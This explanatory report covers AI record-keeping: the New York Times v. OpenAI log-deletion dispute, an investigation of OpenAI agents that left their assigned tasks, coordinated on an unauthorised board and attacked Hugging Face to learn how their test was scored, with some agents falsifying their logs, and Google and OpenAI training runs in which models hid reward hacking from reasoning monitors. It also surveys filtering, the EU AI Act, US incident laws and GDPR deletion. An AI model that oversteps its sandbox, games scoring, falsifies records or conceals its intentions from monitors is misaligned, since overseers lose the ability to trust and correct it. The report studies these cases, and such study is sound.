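On 9 July the publishers filed a much fuller motion (News Plaintiffs, 2026). They allege that since the Times sued, OpenAI has destroyed billions of consumer conversations and nearly all its API logs. They also allege that on at least 24 occasions it compressed tens of billions more, which made them unsearchable. Compression is less serious than deletion because compressed logs can be recovered with extra work, as OpenAI did when it drew the 20 million conversations from compressed storage.

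The publishers say OpenAI kept deleting logs after Wang's May 2025 order. They say more than a million conversations selected for the sample disappeared before OpenAI produced it, and that OpenAI replaced them with others. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The publishers put the total at 10% of the sample, though these two figures seem to add up to slightly less. Their expert believes the replacements made the sample less representative, particularly of conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online.

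They also accuse OpenAI of misleading the court about its ability to search its logs. They say that by June 2023, six months before the lawsuit, OpenAI had assembled 78 million conversations with identifying details removed. Much of the testimony they rely on is blacked out in the public copy of the motion, so outsiders cannot check how well it supports their claims.

The allegation about deletions after the May order is the most serious, because the order was explicit. OpenAI has a stronger defense for deletions in the four months before it, since Wang had refused a general preservation order in January. But a company that faces a lawsuit must normally keep relevant evidence without waiting for a court order. At a hearing in February 2026, Wang said that "how and whether my May 13 order was complied with" was an ongoing issue.

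The publishers want the court to stop OpenAI from relying on the sample, and to find that ChatGPT reproduced their work substantially and systematically. American courts can do something similar when a party loses electronic records it should have kept. A judge can order measures to repair any harm the loss caused the other side. If the party meant to deprive the other side of the evidence, the judge can presume that the lost records were unfavourable to that party. This may produce a fair result between the parties, but nobody would learn from it what the missing conversations contained.

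OpenAI opposed the sanctions motion in mid-August. *OpenAI says news outlets’ sanctions motion seeks to ‘rewrite history’* (MLex, 2026) quotes the company calling the request an "end run around proving their case". OpenAI said it had spent hundreds of hours and millions of dollars on one of the largest productions of evidence in American litigation. It also argued that the publishers had mischaracterised events and were treating routine practices as violations, according to *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (Mealey's, 2026).

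The two sides have accused each other of destroying evidence before. OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* rejects a 2024 accusation that the company erased the publishers' search results, and says the publishers lost no actual data because they could run the searches again. It also accuses the Times of secretly deleting evidence of its own use of OpenAI's models. The court appears not to have ruled on the July motion by late November 2026, so the claims about deletion and redaction remain allegations.

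### What the records of the Hugging Face attack could show

A court case can take years to establish what a log contains. An investigation in the summer of 2026 was much faster, and it had the company's cooperation and far more detailed records.

That July, OpenAI was testing its models' ability to exploit software flaws. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them communicated through an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let three outside investigators, two from the evaluation organisation METR and one from the AI safety group Redwood Research, spend six days at its offices. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found.

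They had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also had 1.2 million entries from the message board, which they pieced together into more than 70,000 messages and files.

The reasoning traces indicate that the main purpose of the attack was to learn how the agents' test was scored, and that agents went ahead despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. A list of actions could not have established this, and someone who saw only the attack might have assumed that the agents were stealing the answers to the test.

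How OpenAI selected the transcripts also affected what the investigators could measure. On the first two visits, they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not use these to estimate how common participation was, because the search was less likely to find agents that stayed out of the attack. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for any agent that had used the message board. From that larger set, the investigators estimated that more than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began had joined the attack.

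The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but not the time of each action, which makes it hard to tell whether one agent prompted another to do something or merely did it first. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct the missing timestamps with the time and computing power available. The investigators estimated them and checked their method against 20 exact timestamps that OpenAI retrieved.

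They also tested how complete the records were by picking 100 messages at random and looking for the action that had sent each one. They concluded that their transcripts covered a little over 90% of agents' activity on the board during the week of the attack. Most transcripts were missing some activity, and a small amount of communication took place elsewhere.

In about 7% of the transcripts, the agents under investigation had falsified entries while producing the record, apparently only as small tests. The investigators could not rule out larger falsifications that they had missed. To rely on an agent's log, an investigator therefore needs a second record that the agent cannot change, such as one that the receiving computer keeps.

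There was also too much material for three people to read. The investigators had more than a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents and spent about $400,000 worth of computing credits. One of these agents overlooked a large amount of data, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The agents doing the analysis also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. The investigators expect that some errors remain.

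Wijk and colleagues had no legal power to demand anything, and OpenAI set the dates they could examine. The two sides agreed on seven questions, six of them close to ones METR had already published and one that OpenAI asked to add. OpenAI could redact confidential information, though the investigators say the text notes any redaction important to their conclusions. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some decisions about wording and redactions. Their report is still much more informative than a company's summary of its own logs would have been, but another company could refuse to allow such an investigation.

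Of the things Ezell and colleagues say investigators need, these investigators had very good activity logs and a fair amount of information about the tools, but much worse access to the system. They could not run the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident, and said that its own researchers could not use it either.

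### Should companies keep retired models?

A log records what a model did on one occasion. An investigator has to run the model again to find out how often it would do the same thing, or what made it do so.

In the Hugging Face case, the creators of the test estimate that 30–40% of its tasks were impossible to complete as intended. Wijk and colleagues think this encouraged agents to look for ways to cheat. An investigator could test the idea by giving the same model only solvable tasks and seeing whether it still cheated. Without that model, nobody can check this plausible explanation directly, since a newer model might behave differently because its developers trained it differently.

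Repeated runs can also show how rare a behaviour is, which one clean log can hardly do. If a model misbehaves in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that it will behave well 300 times in a row (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). An investigator who sees 300 good runs can therefore be fairly confident that the true rate is below 1% under those conditions.

The investigator still needs the old logs, because a re-test has to use the same prompts, settings and tools. In the building firm's case, someone who had the model but not the invoice with the hidden instruction could run the model many times without reproducing the fraud. Even with complete logs, it would be hard to recreate the interactions among 1,200 agents, or websites that have since changed.

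The main objection to keeping models is security. Anyone who stole the model from the Hugging Face attack would have a capable hacking tool. Keeping every old model available for use would also be expensive, because each one occupies computers that could be serving customers.

A company can meet both objections without destroying the model by keeping its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in encrypted storage and not running them. In November 2025, Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. OpenAI encrypted its research model, which could still be tested later if the company keeps both the files and the key.

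There is a strong case for keeping the weights of a model involved in a serious incident. The company already knows that someone may need to examine them, and one encrypted copy does not expose users' conversations the way a large store of logs does. But the copy is of little use to outsiders unless the company also agrees who may run the model, on what kind of isolated computer, and how long it will keep the weights.

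## When suppressing AI outputs also hides the problem

A log can only contain what an AI system received, did and produced. Much of the work of making such a system safe is preventing certain text from appearing at all, which protects users but can also remove signs that something is wrong with the model.

In a hypothetical case, a company finds during testing that its chatbot sometimes explains how to make a poison from garden chemicals. The company has four ways to stop this, and each leaves different evidence.

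### Four ways to stop an answer

A company can train its model to refuse harmful requests. If a user asks for a dangerous recipe and the model declines, the conversation log records both the request and the refusal. An investigator can see who asked and when, but can't tell from the log whether the model would have got the recipe right, because it never wrote one.

The company can also put a filter after the model. The model writes the recipe, but a separate program reads the finished text and blocks it. The draft exists for at least a moment, and the company decides whether to store it.

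A third option is to penalise such text in training. The model writes many practice answers, a grading system scores them, and the training process makes low-scoring text less likely. Developers often teach refusals this way too, but each refusal appears in the log and can be counted, while the log has no record of harmful text the model has become less likely to write and so left out.

Finally, the company can remove pages about poisons from the training data, so the model never learns the recipe. Conversations with the finished model will not show which pages the company removed.

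| Intervention | Where the evidence is | What nobody can find out if the company keeps no record |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal by the model | The conversation log | Who asked, and how often |
| Filter on finished outputs | A log of blocked drafts | What the model wrote, and how often |
| Penalty in training | Training records and a copy of the earlier model | Whether the penalty changed the model's behaviour or only its wording |
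| Filtering of training data | A list of removed items and their sources | What the company removed, and where it came from |

Companies sometimes describe their safety filtering only briefly in public. Google's 2025 *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* mentions "safety filtering in-line with Google's commitment to advancing AI safely and responsibly". Google may have much fuller records internally, but an outsider cannot tell from this description what the filter removed.

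### Blocking with and without a record

Suppose two companies run the same chatbot behind the same filter. Both block a poison recipe and show the user the same error message. The first company stores the request, the blocked response, the filter's score, and the versions of the model and filter. The second stores nothing about blocked outputs.

Months later, the police suspect a user of poisoning his neighbour. With a warrant, they can learn from the first company that he asked for a recipe and that the answer never reached him, but the second company cannot tell them whether he asked. The first company's record may also help the user, since it shows that he did not get the recipe from that conversation.

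A record of blocked outputs is also useful to the company itself. If a filter normally blocks 40 poison recipes a week and blocks 900 after an update to the model, users notice no difference. A company that keeps the record can see that the update has made the model more dangerous, and can repair it. Without the record, the company may find out only when the filter fails, or when a business customer runs the new model without the filter.

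A company could compromise by counting the blocked drafts and then discarding them. The count would show the jump from 40 to 900 without leaving recipes on a server. But nobody could check whether the filter was right to block them, and some might have been warnings about which chemicals not to mix. Keeping a small random sample of the drafts would usually be enough to check the filter's accuracy.

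### Why the publishers wanted logs from before the filter

Bloomberg Law reported that in March 2026 Judge Wang, in the New York Times case, ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million ChatGPT logs from before the company introduced a filter against reproducing protected text.

In their July motion, News Plaintiffs describe two collections, of 78 million and 10 million conversations, that OpenAI staff had assembled for Project Giraffe. This internal project concerned "regurgitation", which means repeating training text closely. Most of its findings are blacked out in the public copy of the motion.

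Later logs would be a poor substitute. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model reproduces a protected article in 50 of every 10,000 conversations and a filter catches 48 of them. The logs of what users received would contain two reproductions, the same number as the logs of an unfiltered model that reproduces articles in only two of every 10,000 conversations.

If the model reproduces articles at a rate p and the filter catches a share c of them, the logs show a rate of p × (1 − c). An investigator who knows c can therefore divide the observed rate by (1 − c) to recover p. However, the answer is very sensitive to c when the filter is good:

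| Share the filter catches | Reproductions in the logs, per 10,000 conversations | Reproductions the model actually wrote |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 20 |
| 96% | 2 | 50 |
| 99% | 2 | 200 |

An investigator who knew only that the filter caught between 90% and 99% of reproduced articles could misjudge how often the model reproduces them by a factor of ten. A filter can also change what people ask for, because someone who keeps getting blocked may give up. Even a complete log of blocked drafts would then understate how often the model would reproduce articles if the company switched the filter off.

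Logs recorded after the filter was introduced are still the right evidence of how much copied text reached readers in that period. To find out whether the model had memorised the articles, an investigator needs earlier logs, the blocked drafts, or access to the model without its filter.

OpenAI objected, with some justification, that the Project Giraffe collections were "non-representative, incomplete sources of user data". OpenAI had assembled the 78 million conversations by June 2023, so they cannot show how later models behaved. The publishers' account also implies that neither collection contains conversations in which ChatGPT looked up articles online and might have copied them that way. The collections are therefore a weak basis for estimating how often ChatGPT has copied articles over its whole history. They are much better evidence of whether the early models could reproduce articles,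 and could help test OpenAI's January 2024 statement that regurgitation was "a rare bug".

The publishers also spent months asking for the larger collection of logs without realising that they already had access to it. In May 2026 OpenAI told them that the collection had been available for them to inspect since April 2025, on a computer that held training data.

### A penalty that reached the reasoning

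A training penalty can make it difficult to tell whether a model has stopped doing something or has only stopped mentioning it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google penalized shortcuts and unintentionally applied the penalty to the model's written reasoning. Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, while the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

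A shortcut here is a way to get a high score without doing the task properly, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, a model asked to write a working program might write one that recognises the test questions and prints the expected answers. If the reasoning trace mentions this plan, a person or a monitoring program can catch it.

According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the run was small and did not contribute to any production model. The 61% measures the model's choice of words, not the number of shortcuts it discussed openly. Google also examined the solutions and found that features associated with shortcuts had become 26% more common, so by that measure the model was cheating more while writing about it less.

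To illustrate how misleading this could be, suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start of training and the number rose by the same 26%. Google's 26% refers to features of the solutions and is not a direct count of shortcuts.

| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts taken | 100 | 126 |
| Mentioned in the reasoning | 89 | 80 |
| Not mentioned | 11 | 46 |

The number of hidden shortcuts would have quadrupled, but someone who relied on the reasoning would think shortcuts had become slightly rarer, and someone who only counted suspicious words would think the problem had shrunk by more than half.

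There is good reason to think the penalty caused this. In a comparable run, after Google had hidden the reasoning, the model wrote about hacking at a roughly constant rate throughout training. This is one comparison involving a small run, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a production model.

Dragan and Popa give the accident as an example of why Google does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Under such a penalty, training can make the model take fewer shortcuts or mention them less often. The second may be easier, and it leaves the developer with a worse record of the same behaviour. A developer can still penalise a shortcut that it detects in the finished program, as long as the grading system does not see the reasoning.

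OpenAI had run into a similar problem. In *CoT Monitoring*, a March 2025 paper, its researchers used GPT-4o to read another model's reasoning during programming tasks. GPT-4o was much better at catching cheating this way than a monitor that saw only the model's actions and outputs. The researchers also trained the model with a penalty for cheating that GPT-4o flagged. With too much of this training, the model learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

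Investigators therefore need to know how a company trained a model before they can decide how far to trust the model's reasoning traces. Those investigating the 2026 attack on Hugging Face relied on such traces to work out why OpenAI's agents had taken part. If OpenAI had penalised any mention of how the test was scored, the agents might have joined the attack for the same reason without writing it down. In Google's run, about one in nine shortcuts went unmentioned even before the penalty had much effect.

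Some models may also be better than others at controlling what appears in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro, an earlier Google model, scores higher on a test of this ability than any current model, and that nobody knew when Google released it because the test did not exist yet. A high score shows that a model can shape its reasoning on request, but not that it hides anything.

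### The abuse images in Amazon's training data

Filtering training data can remove evidence about people who have nothing to do with the AI company. Bloomberg's *Amazon Discovered Child Sex Abuse Content in AI Training Data* (2026) reported in January that Amazon had found hundreds of thousands of suspected abuse images and videos in data gathered to improve its models. Amazon removed them before training and reported them to NCMEC, the American clearing house for such material. But child safety officials said Amazon had not explained where the files came from, which could prevent the police from finding the perpetrators and protecting the children.

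Amazon did not dispute this. A spokesperson said the data came from external sources and that the company lacked details of its origin that could help investigators, according to The Star's *Amazon found ‘high volume’ of child sex abuse material in AI training* (2026). Amazon told Engadget (*Amazon discovered a 'high volume' of CSAM in its AI training data*) that it had warned NCMEC in 2024 that it "would not have sufficient information to create actionable reports". It also said it had deliberately set its scanning threshold to catch too much.

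The threshold mattered a great deal. In reply to an April letter from Senator Chuck Grassley, who chairs the Senate Judiciary Committee, Amazon (2026) said it had made 1,098,047 such reports in 2025. People had since reviewed them and confirmed only 4,376, about one in 250, and Amazon retracted the rest.

The January stories were therefore right that NCMEC could not act on the reports as it received them, but there was far less abuse material than they suggested. Some headlines also treated the reports as evidence of large numbers of AI-generated abuse images. Techdirt's *Six Months Of ‘AI CSAM Crisis’ Headlines Were Based On Misleading Data* points out that none of Amazon's reports concerned AI-generated material. NCMEC had counted them as AI-related because Amazon found the files while developing AI.

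In the same letter, Amazon said it had now identified the web addresses of confirmed files "where available" and given them to NCMEC. This is hard to reconcile with its earlier statement that it had no useful details about the data's origin. Amazon could evidently trace at least some of the files, though it did not say how many.

The web address a file came from can be more useful to the police than the file itself. The copy in a training set shows the abuse, but the website may still have the uploader's account details and IP address. If NCMEC receives the web address a year late, the page may be gone and the website may have deleted its logs.

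Better source details alone would not have been enough. If Amazon had attached a source address to every report, NCMEC would have received more than a million leads to harmless pictures. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley's Big Tech Investigation Yields Child Safety Results*, Amazon staff now check each detection from the public web before reporting it, and the reports include the source address, the file name and the file itself. Amazon made these changes after political pressure. In a letter to NCMEC, Grassley quotes the organisation's observation that the law does not specify what a company's report must include.

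### When suppression loses no evidence

A poison recipe harms nobody if a filter blocks it before the user sees it, but the company cannot take it back once the user has read it. This is a strong argument for blocking outputs first and deciding which ones to keep later. Storing blocked drafts is also risky, because a thief who broke into the store could take hundreds of recipes at once. If a filter blocks a fairly harmless insult, the company may reasonably decide that the draft isn't worth keeping.

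Filtering training data can give better protection than filtering outputs. Someone who steals a model can run it without the output filter, but cannot easily add knowledge the model never acquired. A company may therefore have good reason to filter training data on the most dangerous subjects, even though no one will be able to tell from users' conversations what it removed.

Suppressing an output often destroys little or no evidence. When a model refuses, there is no draft to save, so a log of the request and the refusal is complete. When a filter blocks a draft, the company can usually discard the text if it keeps the request, the settings and the model, because an investigator could run the same request again. Keeping the exact text matters more if the filter may have made a mistake, or if someone claims that part of the answer reached the user.

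Removing a chapter of a published chemistry textbook from training data loses nothing, since libraries still have the book. If a company removes an abuse image that NCMEC already holds, NCMEC still has the image, but the address where the company found this copy may be new information and should go into the report.

A company that uses a training penalty needs to keep a copy of the model from before the penalty and a record of what it penalised. It can then give both versions the same tasks and compare what they do. Comparing only what the two versions wrote about their actions would have made Google's model look as if it had improved.

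## Legal duties to keep AI records, and the privacy case for deleting them

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, will limit AI companies' freedom to decide what to log and when to delete it, at least for some systems. California already requires developers to report certain serious incidents, and New York and Illinois will follow in January 2027. But European data protection law generally bars companies from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

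### What high-risk systems must log

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists uses such as sorting job applications, assessing credit and identifying people by their faces. Annex I covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. Under the Act, the provider is the company that puts a system on the market under its own name, and the deployer is an organisation that uses it.

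The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people spot risks and monitor how the system works in use, but the article doesn't list what to record for most systems. A company selling recruitment software might log that version 3.2 gave an application 41 points at 10:04, but keep neither the application nor the reasons for the score. With only that log, a rejected applicant couldn't prove that the software had marked her down for being a woman.

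The article is more specific about systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera footage. At a minimum, their logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input produced a match, and who checked the result. These records would help someone investigating a wrongful arrest, but they would not show how often the system missed a person it should have found, because the article requires logging only the inputs that led to a match.

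Providers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19*. The European Commission's *Article 26* sets the same minimum for deployers, such as an employer that uses recruitment software. If the employer runs the software on its own servers, the provider may have no logs, so an investigator may need to ask both the provider and the employer. Data protection law can shorten the six-month minimum.

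Six months is short compared with the Act's other periods. Providers must keep a system's documentation for ten years after it goes on the market (artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 18*). The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces some of the Act, can impose fines for up to five years after an infringement. An inspector who arrived in year three could therefore find the software's design documents but no record of what it did to any applicant. A regulator could argue that six months does not suit the purpose of recruitment software, because discrimination often takes longer to discover, but no court appears to have decided the point.

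### Altering a system after an incident

If software that ranks emergency calls puts a heart attack near the bottom of the queue and the caller dies, the European Commission's *Article 73* gives the provider at most ten days after learning of the death to report it. The limit is two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and 15 days for most other serious incidents. The provider can send an incomplete report first and complete it later.

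Under Article 73, the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that "may affect any subsequent evaluation of the causes". Otherwise, engineers who retrain the model at once to see whether the error goes away could destroy the best evidence of the fault.

This rule is weaker than a preservation order. The provider has to inform the authorities but does not need their permission, so it could retrain the system the day after reporting. The rule doesn't mention logs or require the provider to save a copy of the old version, though a careful provider would keep both. The provider must also take corrective action, so it cannot leave a dangerous system running to preserve evidence, but it could switch the system off and keep it unchanged.

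### The dates after the 2026 amendments

The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force that July, postponed most of them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. It did not change the content of the logging and incident rules, and Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows that deployers' six-month duty to keep logs is unchanged.

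| Duty | Who has it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Build systems that log automatically | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 (Annex III) or 2 August 2028 (Annex I) |
| Keep logs for at least six months | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Keep documentation for ten years | Providers of high-risk systems | The same dates |
| Report serious incidents, and tell the authorities before altering the system | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 August 2026 |
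| Document and report serious incidents | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 |

Both artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* and Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including log retention and monitoring requirement* give August 2026 as the start of incident reporting for high-risk systems. But the amendments also postponed the section that defines which systems are high-risk, so it is unclear who would have to report before December 2027.

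If a provider puts a system on the market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules apply only once its design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private employer could therefore still be using recruitment software in 2029 that never had to keep logs.

### General-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, such as the ones behind ChatGPT. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* confirms that the 2026 amendments did not delay these rules. Providers must keep technical documentation of how they trained and tested a model, and give it to the AI Office on request. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also report serious incidents to the AI Office, as Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance Reporting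 Serious AI Incidents* explains.

None of these rules sets a retention period for users' conversations. Under a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in 2025, companies should keep what they gather about a serious incident for at least five years. This helps only if a company learns of the incident before deleting its ordinary logs.

The amendments did give the AI Office a useful new power to order a company to retain all data and documents that the Office considers necessary for checking compliance with the Act, and to fine a company that disobeys. The power covers systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, with some exceptions, and AI built into the largest online platforms, so it would reach most well-known chatbots. But the Office may use what it collects only for the purposes of the Act, so an injured user could not count on getting the records from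 it for a lawsuit.

### Incident reports in California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of the most powerful AI models. They must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent threat to the public, according to Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law*. Under the statute's text, reproduced by the legal research service CounselStack, the report must give the incident's date, the reasons it qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved the company's internal use of a model.

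A company could describe the Hugging Face attack in such a report on a single page. Investigators needed about 1,300 transcripts to work out why the agents joined in, and the reporting duty doesn't require a developer to keep such records. After filing its report, a developer could delete the logs on its normal schedule unless a lawsuit, an investigation or another law required it to keep them.

SB 53 does contain one duty to keep records. A developer that redacts part of a safety document before publishing it must keep the full version for five years. This preserves a record of what the company planned and assessed, but not of what the model did. That record could matter a great deal if a prosecutor later asked what the company knew.

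The public may see little of what AI developers report to California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that incident reports are exempt from the state's public records law, though officials may share them with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. The California Legislature's *SB 53* also requires large developers to send the state confidential summaries of how they assess catastrophic risks from using their own models internally.

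New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires large developers to report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 takes effect at the same time and, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), will require annual independent audits from 2028. Because auditors need records to examine, the Illinois law may encourage developers to keep more of them. But neither law appears to require developers to keep the logs related to an incident.

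### What these laws leave out

The construction firm lost €40,000 when its AI agent paid a fraudster, but none of these laws would have required anyone to keep the log that showed the hidden instruction. Paying invoices is not on the EU's high-risk list. The loss is far too small for California's law, which covers events such as damage of more than a billion dollars or deaths after a developer loses control of a model.

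Most chatbot conversations fall outside the logging rules for the same reason. So does the software that removes war footage from social media, because content moderation is not on the high-risk list either. The AI Act excludes military systems and generally does not cover research and testing before a product reaches the market. None of the four laws specifically requires a company to keep reasoning traces, drafts that a filter blocked, or the weights of a retired model.

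### The order to X about Grok

A regulator can fill some of these gaps by ordering a company to keep its records. In early January 2026, people were using Grok, the chatbot built into X, to produce sexualised images of women and children. Reuters' *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents* (2026) reported on 8 January that the Commission had ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026.

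The Commission acted under the Digital Services Act by extending an earlier order about X's algorithms and the spread of illegal content, according to CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok*. Digital Watch's *EU instructs X to keep all Grok chatbot records* dates the earlier order to January 2025, when critics claimed that X was amplifying far-right posts before the German elections. The Commission's spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, described the message to X as "keep your internal documents, don't get rid of them" (GDN Online's *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

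The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* describes the order as preventive, because the Commission had not yet opened an investigation into Grok. It opened one later that month. The early order was sensible, because a regulator may lose records if it has to finish its preliminary inquiries before it can stop deletion.

The order also covered internal documents, which, unlike logs of users' requests, could show whether staff had warned about the image tool before its release. But an order to keep "all" data, read literally, includes the images themselves, and possessing some of them may be a crime. X would have to block almost all of its own staff from accessing those.

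As announced, X's duty ends on 31 December 2026. If the Commission still needs the records then, it will have to extend the order again.

### The case for deletion

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, treats personal data as a risk to the person it describes. A company may process only the personal data it needs for a specific purpose (data minimisation), and may keep it in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires (storage limitation). The possibility that an investigator may one day want a conversation is unlikely to count as a specific purpose.

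Another argument for deletion is that keeping everything preserves far more conversations than investigators need. If one chatbot conversation in 100,000 later matters to an investigation, a company that keeps them all to preserve that one also keeps 99,999 others.

A 2006 EU law required phone and internet companies to keep records of who had contacted whom, when and from where, for between six months and two years. The EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014, partly because it covered practically everybody, including people with no connection to any serious crime. A general duty to keep chatbot conversations would be considerably more intrusive, because it would cover what people said, which the 2006 law did not.

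Stored records of what people say in confidence can also leak. In 2020 a hacker who had stolen the records of about 33,000 patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy company, tried to blackmail patients individually by threatening to publish what they had told their therapists. Many people now tell chatbots similar things. Deleting the records eliminates the risk of a leak, which encryption and access controls can only reduce.

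Governments can demand whatever a company has kept. In 2022 Facebook complied with a valid warrant and gave police in Nebraska private messages in which a mother and her teenage daughter discussed abortion pills. Courts later jailed them both. Logs that a legislature wants kept as evidence against an AI company can just as easily be used as evidence against its users, and a later government may prosecute things that were legal when the user wrote about them.

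People who know that their chatbot conversations are kept may say less. The legal scholar Jonathon Penney reported in 2016 that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related subjects fell by almost 30% after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in June 2013. Those readers were worried about government surveillance rather than a company's retention period, so the effect on chatbots could be much smaller. But someone who is thinking about suicide has more to hide than someone reading an encyclopedia, and may have nobody else to talk to.

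A company could compromise by deleting ordinary conversations and keeping those that safety software flags. This affects far fewer people than keeping everything, but the software will flag some people wrongly, and they may have been discussing the most sensitive subjects. Human reviewers confirmed only about one in 250 of Amazon's reports of suspected child abuse images. With a similar error rate, a store of flagged conversations would consist almost entirely of innocent people's private conversations. A company could set a stricter threshold than Amazon did, but it would then miss more real cases.

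### When a duty to keep logs produces fewer of them

A company can obey a rule to keep its logs by creating fewer logs. Every record it must store for six months costs money, may leak and may end up in court. If the law applies only to records that exist, the cheapest response is to record less, move the processing to customers' computers, or sell more of the zero-retention services some companies already offer.

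There seems to be no evidence yet that a retention law has had this effect on AI companies, which have their own reasons to keep logs. Engineers need them to fix faults, and security staff need them to catch intruders. The risk is greatest for records that are mainly useful to outsiders, such as reasoning traces or blocked drafts.

Lawmakers can deal with this by specifying what a system must record as well as how long the company must keep it. The AI Act specifies both for remote biometric identification. For other high-risk systems, its wording is so general that a provider can comply with a log that explains very little. There is no minimum logging requirement for an ordinary chatbot.

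### A deletion request during an investigation

In a hypothetical case, a man in Lyon with schizophrenia tells a companion chatbot in February that his medication makes him tired. The chatbot encourages him to stop taking it and spend more time talking to the chatbot. He ends up in hospital. The AI Act bans systems that exploit a person's disability to distort their behaviour in ways that cause significant harm, and in April the AI Office starts investigating whether the chatbot violates this ban. On 10 April it orders the company to keep the relevant conversations. On 20 April the man, embarrassed by what he wrote, asks the company to delete everything it has about him.

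The GDPR gives him a right to erasure, for instance if he withdraws his consent or the company no longer needs the data. The company must normally respond to his request within a month. But the right does not apply where the company must keep the data to meet a duty under EU or national law, and the AI Office's order creates such a duty. The company can therefore refuse to delete the February conversation, but it must tell him why and that he can complain to the data protection authority.

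The exception covers only what the order makes necessary. The company should keep the conversation, its date, the model version and any safety flags, and delete his unrelated chats about football and holidays. It has no right to use the retained conversation to train its next model, and it must delete that conversation too once the investigation is over and no other legal reason to keep it remains. The GDPR determines which duty prevails and for how long, so the two conflict much less than they first appear to.

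The result changes if he makes his request on 1 April, before the order. Another exception lets a company keep data it needs to establish, exercise or defend a legal claim, and a user's stay in hospital makes a claim easy to foresee. However, this exception allows the company to keep the conversation but does not require it to. A company that expects the record to be damaging can delete it promptly, nine days before the AI Office's order arrives, and point out that the user asked.

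The man could protect his own case by downloading a copy first, since the GDPR also gives him a right of access. But his copy would not help the AI Office find out whether the chatbot had treated hundreds of other patients the same way.

A real conflict can arise if the order comes from outside Europe. The exception for legal duties covers only duties under EU and national law, so an order from an American court does not qualify. The company might rely on the exception for legal claims, but with less certainty. OpenAI faced this situation in the New York Times case, when an American judge ordered it to preserve chats even where a privacy law required deletion.

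Article 26 of the AI Act combines a duty to delete data with a duty to keep a record. Police who use software to search recorded footage for a suspect's face generally need authorisation, which they can request up to 48 hours afterwards. If the judge or other authority refuses, the police must stop the search and delete the personal data linked to it, but they must still document in the police file that they used the system. A regulator could later confirm that officers had run the search, but could no longer check whether the software had picked out the right person.

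## How to design removal that keeps a protected record

A company can take an item out of public view within seconds and still keep a copy that almost nobody can open. One design has seven steps. The company stops displaying or outputting the item, moves it to encrypted quarantine, writes a decision record, and starts a retention period that depends on how serious the item is. It suspends deletion if a preservation order arrives, releases the item only under fixed rules, and finally deletes it in a way that outsiders can check.

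Unlike most proposed evidence lockers, this quarantine would hold everything the company removes, at least briefly, so nobody would have to recognise evidence of a war crime at the time of removal.

### A removed video

Suppose a platform's classifier removes the media centre's video of an armed group executing prisoners. The page now shows a short notice, and users can no longer watch or share the video.

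The system encrypts the file with a random key that it uses for nothing else, then moves it to storage that the public website cannot reach. The caption, comments and upload details go with it. The platform erases its ordinary copy only after checking that everything has arrived.

Next, the software writes the decision record, which includes the classifier's score, whether a user or a government had reported the video, the file's hash, and a quarantine number. Decision records contain no footage, so an auditor can read thousands of them without watching videos of people dying.

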